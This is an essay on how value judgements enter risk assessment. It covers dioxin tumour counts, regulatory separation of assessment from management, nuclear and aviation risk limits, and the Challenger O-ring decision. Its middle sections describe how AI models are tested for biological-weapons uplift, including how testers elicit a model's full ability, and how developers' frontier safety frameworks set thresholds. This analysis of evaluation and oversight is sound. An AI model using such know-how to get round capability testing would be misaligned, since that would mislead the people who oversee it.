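Douglas argues against Jeffrey's division of labour on the grounds that scientists make many of their choices long before they have a probability to report. Her evidence comes from research on dioxins, a class of industrial pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given the most toxic dioxin, and regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: Kociba's team for the original study, Robert Squire for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a panel of seven in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. The seven panel members could not agree even with a new classification system, so they voted, and a published account described agreement among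 four of them as "consensus".

A pathologist has to classify each doubtful growth as harmless or cancerous. Calling them all harmless will produce few false positives and probably some false negatives, making the chemical look safer than it is. Calling them all cancerous has the opposite effect. Pathologists are usually not told which animals received the chemical, so that any bias affects both groups alike. This precaution could not fully work here because the livers at the two higher doses also showed signs of poisoning that a pathologist would recognise, and most of the doubtful growths were in those livers. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading.

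The study left open the larger question of whether dioxin is harmless below some dose. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours. Toxicologists who believe in a safe dose could add that the tumours at higher doses might be a by-product of liver poisoning, which itself has a threshold. Their opponents replied that the study, with 50 female rats at each dose, was too small to detect a weak effect. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1 per cent of animals, there would be only a 39 per cent chance of seeing even one extra case among 50, yet the same effect in a million people would mean 10,000 extra cases. Both readings were plausible. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than those that assumed none, such as the United States.

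A legislator who receives the final figure cannot replace the pathologist's values with her own, because she never learns how many growths were doubtful. Douglas concludes that scientists who can foresee the consequences of an error must weigh them, as anyone else must. She does not think values can count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe it is, and a preference about errors should affect only how much evidence a scientist demands. The distinction is sound in principle, but an outsider could hardly tell from a pathologist's tally whether she was influenced by wanting a particular result or by a preference about errors.

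### Reporting the doubt

The most careful defence of keeping values out is Betz (2013), *In defence of the value free ideal*. Betz agrees that a scientist who must announce that dioxin does or does not cause cancer will have to weigh how bad each possible error would be, but he denies that she must make so definite a claim. She can report a range of tumour counts instead of one, run the calculation with and without a threshold, and vary the significance level to see what changes. If she knows very little, she can say only that some outcome is consistent with current understanding. By weakening her claims, she can eventually reach one that is as certain, for practical purposes, as the claim that coal burns. Betz takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. It describes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full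 probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

His motive is political. He thinks elected institutions should set collective goals in a democracy, and that experts who build their own preferences into the findings take some of that power for themselves. This is a serious objection to Douglas, because even if the pathologists must weigh public health against the costs to industry, nobody chose them to do it.

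In a 2009 book, in a passage Betz quotes, Douglas argued that experts cannot avoid value judgements by being open about their uncertainty. An expert who states her uncertainty must still judge that the statement is accurate enough, and dismissing the remaining doubt as unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz answers that the remaining doubt can become too small to matter to anyone.

Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, collect several objections to this answer. The most practical is that claims as certain as "coal burns" are seldom informative. A forecast that average temperature will change by somewhere between −5°C and 15°C over the next century is safe but useless to anyone planning a sea wall. They also cite Daniel Steel, who points out that scientists can be uncertain even about what is possible, and Rune Nyrup, who thinks so many choices go into a result that scientists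 cannot identify them all, let alone report them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, similarly concludes that people who advise policy makers cannot, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements.

These objections refute the claim that careful reporting removes values altogether, but they are a much weaker case against the practice itself. If the 1990 panel had published the number of doubtful slides and the result under each way of counting them, a regulator could have decided how to count them herself. The pathologists would still have made some choices, including which doubts to mention, but the important choices would be visible.

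### The 1983 separation

American regulators had to settle the matter in practice, at least for chemicals. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed how federal agencies assessed health risks. The committee told agencies in *Recommendations*, a chapter of its report, to keep a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management. Assessment describes the possible health effects of exposure to a substance as accurately as possible. Management weighs those effects against the other consequences of regulating, and value judgements belong here. The committee feared that if people saw the cost of a regulation influencing the science, they would trust neither the assessment nor the decision.

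The committee wrote that assessment could not be made completely free of policy, and that the basic problem was how little anyone knew about the hazards. Where the science does not settle a question, an assessor has to choose between assumptions that are all consistent with it, such as that dioxin has a safe threshold or that it has none. The committee called these choices "inference options" and wanted uniform guidelines for them. A guideline prevents an assessor from choosing the assumption that suits a particular company or campaign, but it still involves a value choice, because whoever writes it decides in advance whether the agency will err towards too much regulation or too little.

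The separation is also incomplete because assessors and managers need to talk to each other. Assessors cannot calculate future exposures until they know which policies are under consideration, and managers need to know how weak the evidence is and which assumptions most affect the result. The committee therefore declined to recommend putting assessors in a separate organisation. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that separating the staffs reduced management's influence on assessment. The committee preferred written assessments that distinguish the scientific basis of a conclusion from the policy basis, reviewed by independent scientists. This aim is more modest than separation and probably more achievable, but it still relies on the experts to recognise which of their assumptions are policy choices. A later Council report, in 1996, also called for public deliberation during the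 assessment.

### Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities

People who test an AI model for dangerous capabilities face choices similar to the toxicologist's, but have far less experience to draw on. The usual example of such a capability is helping someone make biological weapons.

The assessment starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what they would need to do, and where the AI model could help. Deciding whose misuse to worry about is a value choice. Novices are numerous but lack most of the skills they would need, while a trained biologist may need help with only one difficult step. A test designed around novices can miss the help that matters to the biologist. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Nobody tests for the dangers left off the list, so those dangers are accepted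 by default.

Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use substitute tasks such as questions about laboratory methods, planning exercises or harmless procedures that require similar skills. Someone has to set the pass mark and decide how to score a plan that is mostly right but contains an error a competent person might notice. As with the doubtful growth on the slide, marking the plan as a failure makes a miss more likely, and marking it as a success makes a false alarm more likely.

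A high score proves little if people could do as well without the model, so testers may compare a group that has it with a group that has only ordinary resources. They must decide whether those resources include older AI models. If so, each new model may seem to add little, even when the series as a whole has added a great deal. Testers must also decide what counts as a difference. Suppose 10 of 20 people succeed with the model and 5 of 20 without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −4 to 54 percentage points, so the result is not statistically significant. How developers report this result will depend on whether they ask for proof of danger, which the trial did not find, or proof of safety, which the trial did not provide because it failed to exclude a large effect.

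Models often perform below their full ability because they refuse to answer, receive poor instructions or lack a tool they need. Testers try to bring out their full ability with better instructions, extra tools, further training and repeated attempts. Deciding when to stop is a value choice, because more effort costs money and delays the release, while less effort makes testers more likely to miss something the model can do. The number of attempts can greatly change the result. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success on each independent try has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. Testers who allow ten tries are making assumptions about an attacker's patience and ability to tell a good answer from a bad one.

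The last step, from scores to harm, has the least evidence. A real attack also requires materials, practical skill, a way past the safeguards and a person who wants to carry it out. Testers who know little about one of these can treat it as a serious obstacle or assume that the attacker overcomes it. As with the lowest dose of dioxin, both assumptions may fit the data, and they can lead to very different estimates.

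### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy called for stronger safeguards when a model reached certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to substantially help someone obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company called the safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action", taken because it could not clearly rule out the danger.

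This put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. In the formula, that amounts to a low threshold, although the reported decision gave no probability or ratio of losses. Some of the reasons are easy to infer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that someone might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". A miss could therefore do enormous harm. A false alarm would have fairly minor consequences, because Anthropic did not have to withhold the model. It released Opus 4 with tighter security against theft and automated systems that watched for dangerous content, and it could return to the lighter safeguards if further testing justified them. If the only alternative had been to cancel the release, the threshold would have been higher, even with the same evidence and the same concern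 for the public.

Kaplan's remark also slightly supports Betz. Kaplan said only that something was possible. Ward and Creel consider such statements hard to base policy on, but this one was useful because Anthropic had chosen to act on dangers it could not exclude. Somebody still had to decide how much evidence was enough to exclude a danger. When Anthropic said that it had ruled out the need for its next, stricter level of safeguards, it accepted a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Obsolete objected that the company had dropped a 2023 commitment to define detailed warning-sign tests for that level before training a model like this one. Anthropic replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the level, and the company also judged whether it had followed that policy.

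By 2026 testers had more guidance, but no settled method. Ziosi and colleagues point to specific, easily updatable technical guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Britain's AI Security Institute, and to researchers who are adapting methods of risk analysis from nuclear power and aviation. They still describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature. A model's abilities depend on its instructions, the tools connected to it and the other software it works with, so a result from one setup may not hold in another. The conditional reporting Betz recommends is therefore especially useful. A developer could state that the model failed a task in ten attempts, with certain tools and a particular pass mark, and also give the result for a hundred attempts. A regulator who expects more patient attackers could use the second figure.

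## Who sets the acceptable level of risk

A regulator may know how often an AI model succeeds in a hundred attempts and still not know how many successes are too many. Engineers used to have the same problem with bridges and boilers, and mostly settled it without discussion. Whipple (1985), in *Opportunities for the Social Sciences in Risk Analysis*, recalls that they built margins of safety into their designs, wrote the margins into codes and adjusted them when something failed. They treated the remaining risk as tolerable and did not analyse it. Since the late 1960s, people who want an explicit answer have looked for it in the risks the public already takes, in what people say when asked, and in the decisions of public authorities.

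### What people have already accepted

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society had already reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths through trial, error and correction. He thought the acceptable level of risk could therefore be found in accident statistics. This method is called "revealed preference" because it infers what people want from what they do. It assumes that accident records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to guide future decisions.

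Starr drew three tentative conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People appeared to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks. And the acceptable risk R seemed to grow with roughly the cube of the benefit B:

R ∝ B³

If that were right, people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

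Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his finding that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit. Starr had used evidence that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But a miner would earn something even for safe work, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for basic services and found that the rest of the wage rose roughly in a straight line with the danger. For other voluntary activities, the best fit made risk proportional to the benefit raised to the power 1.8. For involuntary ones the power was about 6, although that curve rested on only three points: cars, airlines and electricity. Doubling the benefit would then justify about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and 64 times for involuntary ones. The fitted curves also cross, so there is no fixed ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks.

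The benefit estimates were no more certain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gave about $100. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

Better data would not solve the whole problem. Car travel in America grew about sevenfold while disposable income grew fourfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford cars, whatever they thought of the danger. Accident records also measure actual risk, while people act on the risk they perceive, often with poor information. Someone who bought a Ford Pinto without knowing about its fuel tank did not reveal how much fire risk she would accept. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had attached proper warnings to his results, but others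 were citing the results almost as laws of human behaviour.

### What people say they would accept

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly about risk, a method known as "expressed preference". They questioned 76 people connected with the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants considered most of the existing risks too high. They saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefits, but they were willing to accept higher risks for greater benefits. So Starr may have been right that people tolerate more risk for a greater benefit, but wrong to assume that they find existing risks acceptable.

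Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online, and dropped eight who had not read the instructions. Each participant first rated either the risks or the benefits of the 30 items, giving the lowest a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion. The participants then judged whether each risk was acceptable. The instructions defined an acceptable level as "good enough", meaning that further safety would not be worth the cost. Anyone who thought an activity too dangerous had to say how many times safer it should be, and anyone who thought it needlessly safe could say how many times riskier it might become. Dividing the perceived risk by the average answer gives the acceptable level. For example, nuclear power scored 64 for risk, and the people who had rated risks wanted it 2.5 times safer, so the acceptable level was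 about 26.

Some of the other answers would make strange regulations. The same group wanted cars to be about eight times safer and skiing twelve times safer, but would have left smoking as it was and let commercial aviation become somewhat riskier. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet the average answer called for them to be only 1.1 times safer. Participants also agreed less about acceptability (at most 0.28 on an index from 0 to 1) than about risks (0.37) or benefits (0.50). The instructions had warned participants, who were paid $3 for about 90 minutes of work, that the task was "difficult, if not impossible".

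The surveys show much more clearly which features of a risk trouble people. Participants rated every item on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how well scientists understand it. Two factors explained most of the variation. One was dread, which people feel most about catastrophic, deadly and uncontrollable dangers, and the other was uncertainty about dangers that are new, delayed or poorly understood. These factors help to explain why nuclear power worries people more than cars, which kill far more of them. The ranking of the 30 risks had barely changed in almost 40 years, although dread had become more important. An authority could learn from such a survey which features to give extra weight, but it would still have to choose a number for the acceptable level of risk.

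### The American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was interested in both methods. It paid for *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980). Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, proposed a standard for reactors, but the commissioners chose the figures in the end.

Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 without defining it. For two decades, regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection, but they had no method for calculating the remaining risk until 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recounts this history in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). In May 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Commission's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards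 recommended numerical goals. The committee produced the first draft in 1980, although it considered setting the criteria mainly a social and political task.

The draft gave most risks two limits, a ceiling that no plant should exceed and a lower figure to aim for. For delayed deaths from cancer, the committee used coal as its standard. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it proposed a ceiling of 10 deaths for nuclear power and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, partly accommodating the kind of dread that the surveys had found.

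The industry had its own proposals. Starr argued that a reactor's owners have so much money at stake that protecting their investment may require more safety than the public would demand. He accepted that this holds only for safety features that protect the plant. Owners gain much less from a containment building or a remote site, so he wanted the regulator to set those requirements. A proposal from the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, largely fits his argument. Its limit for serious damage to the reactor core, which can ruin the owner, was 1 in 10,000 a year, the same figure that the advisory committee proposed as a goal for core melts. The Forum was more lenient about radiation exposure, where the public bore the harm. It would have required companies to spend up to $100 per person-rem (a unit of the total dose to a population) to reduce that exposure, while the Commission's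 1982 draft set the figure at $1,000. The Forum had a reasonable basis for its figure, which was comparable with typical spending on other health and safety measures.

In 1981 the Commission held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft for comment in February 1982, revised it in 1983 and tried it out for two years. The final policy, in August 1986, had two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and their risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives give these goals some precision:

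- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

If 1 person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first objective allows the plant to add

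1/2,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/2,000,000

or one chance in 2 million a year. The Commission thought 0.1 per cent was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It also said that a risk above 0.1 per cent would not necessarily be significant. The figure is a reasonable reading of "no significant additional risk", but so is 0.5 per cent.

The choice of what to measure mattered as much as the percentage. The 1983 version of the cancer objective covered everyone within 50 miles of a plant. Reducing the distance to 10 miles made it stricter, because the average no longer included distant residents who would receive little radiation. But the advisory committee noted in 1985 that the objective does not depend on how many people live within that distance. If 1 person in 500 dies of cancer each year, a plant may add an annual risk of 1 in 500,000. A plant with 10,000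 neighbours could therefore cause 0.02 deaths a year and one with a million neighbours could cause two, and both would meet the objective. The objectives also count only deaths. In 1980 the committee had discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer but proposed no limit. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan forced large numbers of people from their homes but caused few deaths from radiation.

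The Commission told its staff to use the goals in judging whether the regulations were adequate, but said they could not be the only basis for licensing a plant. It dropped its proposed limit on core melts and its $1,000 guideline from the final list of objectives. Members of the public could comment on the figures, and some groups discussed them at the workshops, but nobody asked the neighbours of any particular plant for their consent.

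### Britain after Sizewell B

British regulators published their limits because Sir Frank Layfield recommended it in his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. He asked the Health and Safety Executive to publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power (Health and Safety Executive, 1988). He believed that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. He also found that the safety criteria of the Central Electricity Generating Board, which wanted to build the station, differed from those of the nuclear inspectors. The Health and Safety Executive later amended the inspectors' principles in response.

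The Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in February 1988 and invited comments until 6 May (Hansard, 1988). In July, ministers told Parliament that 24 organisations and individuals had replied and that the official advisory committee on nuclear safety had given its advice (Hansard, 1988). From 9 January 1989 the public could read the comments (Hansard, 1989), and a revised version of the paper appeared in 1992. The paper gave people specific figures to disagree with, but Layfield wanted public opinion to underlie the limits, and 24 replies to a document that already contained the figures are thin evidence of what the public thought.

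The British scheme has three bands. The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* gives the highest risk that a member of the public should face from a nuclear installation as 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 100,000 for a new station. The Health and Safety Executive compared the 1 in 10,000 figure with the average person's risk of dying in a traffic accident. A risk above the limit is intolerable whatever the benefits. A risk below about 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and regulators usually ask for little more. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means paying for an improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

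Suppose a filter at an old plant would cut the yearly risk to each of 100 people from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000, and would last for 40 years. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

100 × (1/20,000 − 1/50,000) × 40 = 0.12

If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £240,000. A filter costing £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British duty, whether the operator must buy it depends on what counts as gross disproportion. If the threshold is three times the benefit, the operator can refuse to spend more than £720,000, but if it is ten times, the limit is £2.4 million and the operator has to buy the filter. The law doesn't set a multiple, so the operator has to make a case and the inspector has to decide whether to accept it.

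This arrangement divides the decision more finely than the American one. The regulator sets the outer limits, and engineers who know the plant look for worthwhile improvements within them. Their duty continues after they meet the limit, so they have less reason to design right up to it. Designers can also adopt the regulator's lower figure as their own target. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* explains that the designers of the UK EPR, a reactor intended for Britain, chose safety objectives that matched the broadly acceptable level.

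In aviation, too, regulators rather than manufacturers set the acceptable level of risk. American and European regulators require any failure that would be catastrophic for a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer's engineers estimate the probability and argue that the design meets this limit.

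### How AI developers set their own thresholds

Companies developing the most advanced AI models set their own risk limits and write the argument that they have met them. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing such models and acting on the results. It usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish these policies, and the European Union's Code of Practice now also calls for them.

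In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, later revised), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the policies of twelve developers with practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: how a company finds risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, if the policy never mentioned the matter, to 100 per cent. One researcher scored the first three areas and another the fourth, then two more checked the results for consistency. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 per cent and Cohere the lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

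Every developer scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent. xAI's policy refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But no company attaches a probability to that harm. A 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people means 10 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million chance means 0.001. OpenAI's definition covers both cases, whereas the nuclear objectives at least distinguish between them.

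The assessors also checked whether companies had consulted others about how much risk to accept. Almost every policy scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind received 10 per cent for drawing on research and on information from industry forums. Companies did better on sharing information with governments, although most scored 25 per cent or less. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90 per cent. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection. Such notice is useful to a regulator, but it comes after the company has applied its own threshold and does not involve consulting anyone about how much risk the public should bear.

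Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written policies rather than their conduct. A company might consult officials privately or take more care than it promises, and another might break its promises. The benchmark is deliberately demanding and comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same people at SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its policy. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the absence of probabilities and consultation from the policies, which anyone can check by reading them.

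### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

The assessment covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version tied capability thresholds to fixed sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, and the company gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protection under it in 2025. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3 in February 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a detailed and mostly critical account of the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

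Version 3 replaces fixed levels with an analysis that must make a strong case for safety. Anthropic has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safeguards, which it treats as public goals and can revise. It also has to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, but outside review of these reports is mandatory only in certain circumstances. Senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto major advances in capability. The strict safeguards against biological and chemical weapons remain, but Mowshowitz found that the policy no longer covered radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

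Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Anthropic's firmest promises apply when it is ahead of its competitors, and it says it will at least try to match any strong safeguards they adopt. The change was less abrupt than it looks, because version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk.

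Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thinks the new version still puts pressure on the company to reduce risks. Mowshowitz disagrees, because Anthropic both makes the argument for safety and decides whether it is good enough. He sees the old thresholds as a way for the company to bind itself, since it would have to keep an expensive promise or admit to breaking it. His criticism is persuasive about enforcement but weaker as a defence of the old thresholds, because Anthropic also set those and could rewrite them, as it did.

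One of the thresholds covers AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A few days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

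The announcement counts against the suspicion that a company will always interpret its own thresholds leniently, since Anthropic could have waited for firmer evidence. But a company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold if it does not then have to stop. According to Mowshowitz, version 3 has no fixed test that a model must pass before release. A plant that missed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals did not automatically have to close either, but its owner had not written the goals and could not decide alone what would happen next.

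### Should developers choose the threshold?

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, and some thresholds are hard to write without that knowledge. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, for example, is a generational advance in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. An outsider would struggle to define such a measure or notice when a model had reached it. Stelling and colleagues also suspect that a good standard would need some methods that do not exist yet. A regulator who fixed the details today might require companies to measure the wrong thing for years.

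A further advantage is speed, because a company can change a threshold as soon as its researchers find a problem with it. American nuclear regulators took seven years to get from their advisers' recommendation to a final policy, but reactors changed slowly in that time. Mowshowitz estimates that new AI models come out about every two months.

A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it when it becomes inconvenient. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, had no such thresholds. xAI may have had good reasons for removing them, but it published no explanation that would let outsiders judge whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments. Every developer has a similar incentive,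 because lenient thresholds let it release products sooner. Clauses that measure risk against competitors strengthen that incentive, since one company's leniency can then justify another's.

Starr's argument about reactor owners suggests that self-interest is likely to help when the company itself would lose a lot. A core melt destroys the owner's plant, whereas a developer's AI model is undamaged when a terrorist gets help from it. Lawsuits and lost customers would hurt the developer, though probably not in proportion to the deaths. Theft of the model is closer to a core melt, because the company loses something valuable. Consistent with this, Stelling and colleagues found that companies set clearer thresholds for security against theft than for safeguards against misuse. But they also point out that security teams can borrow from established practice, so self-interest may be only part of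 the explanation.

Developers' knowledge of their models is a good reason to let them propose what to measure and revise it quickly. It does not entitle them to decide what chance of a mass-casualty attack other people should live with, any more than knowing about aircraft entitles a manufacturer to choose the permitted rate of catastrophic failure. A regulator could set that limit and require developers to show which capabilities and safeguards keep them within it. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet estimate the probability of such an attack with much confidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a method for calculating reactor risks before it adopted its goals, and it still warned its staff about the uncertainties. Until a comparable method exists for AI, a regulator might have to start with a list of outcomes that developers must prevent, much like the one Meta wrote for itself.

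## How warnings travel between engineers, managers and regulators

Whoever sets a limit on risk usually relies on others to find out whether a machine meets it. The engineers who test a part know it best, but the official who decides whether to use it may work in another city and have thousands of other parts to think about. As findings move up an organisation, people shorten them, sort them into official categories and add their own conclusions. Investigators have documented this closely in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

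### The seals in Challenger's boosters

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, built by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch either ring. But after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches.

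NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was responsible for the boosters. In December 1982 it reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, because the metal parts moved apart under pressure and the second ring could lose contact. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed afterward that the second ring would work in all but exceptional cases.

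In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and gas blew past the first ring in two of the main joints. Thiokol's engineers suspected the cold, which makes rubber slower to spring back. In flight, a ring had a fraction of a second to seal. In a bench test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

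This concern reached managers at Marshall in February 1985 as part of an 18-page briefing. The version for NASA's top-level review was a single chart, which listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy". The chart omitted temperature, and the redundancy it cited was the backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on.

That summer, Thiokol found that a ring in another kind of joint had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", which required his office to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint six times in a row, and the senior officials responsible for launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The ordinary reporting system did not alert them either, because staff logged only anomalies and Mulloy's project did not class ring erosion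 as one.

The history of the damage reached NASA headquarters once, in August 1985, in enough detail that the Rogers Commission thought officials should have ordered repairs before the next flight. The briefing described the lack of a good second seal as "most critical". But it also advised that the shuttle could safely keep flying if every joint passed a leak check, so officials who wanted to continue had the engineers' approval.

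### The teleconference

On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the next morning's Challenger launch by telephone. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, because they had no flight experience below that temperature. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had written to his vice president six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives. When somebody asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. Somebody else pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

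The records of earlier flights contained a good answer, but nobody had put it together. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings. There were seven of these, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and they showed no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. The Rogers Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

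7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.0033

or about 1 in 300. The investigators divided the flights after seeing the results, so this figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence. But Challenger's joints were at 31°F when it took off, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Thiokol's team then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off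 his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that he had changed his mind because "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening its engineers were trying to show that the boosters would fail. The evidence could not establish this, since most damaged seals had held. In terms of the error-cost threshold, the managers were acting as if a needless delay were worse than a lost shuttle. Probably none of them believed that. They had changed the standard of proof without noticing, and Lund said he realised this only several days later.

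When Thiokol came back on the line, a manager read out the reasons for launching, and Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke. Boisjoly thought managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it, and he felt he had done all he could. The people in Alabama and Florida had not heard the private discussion, so they did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, but they would have found out if someone had asked Boisjoly by name.

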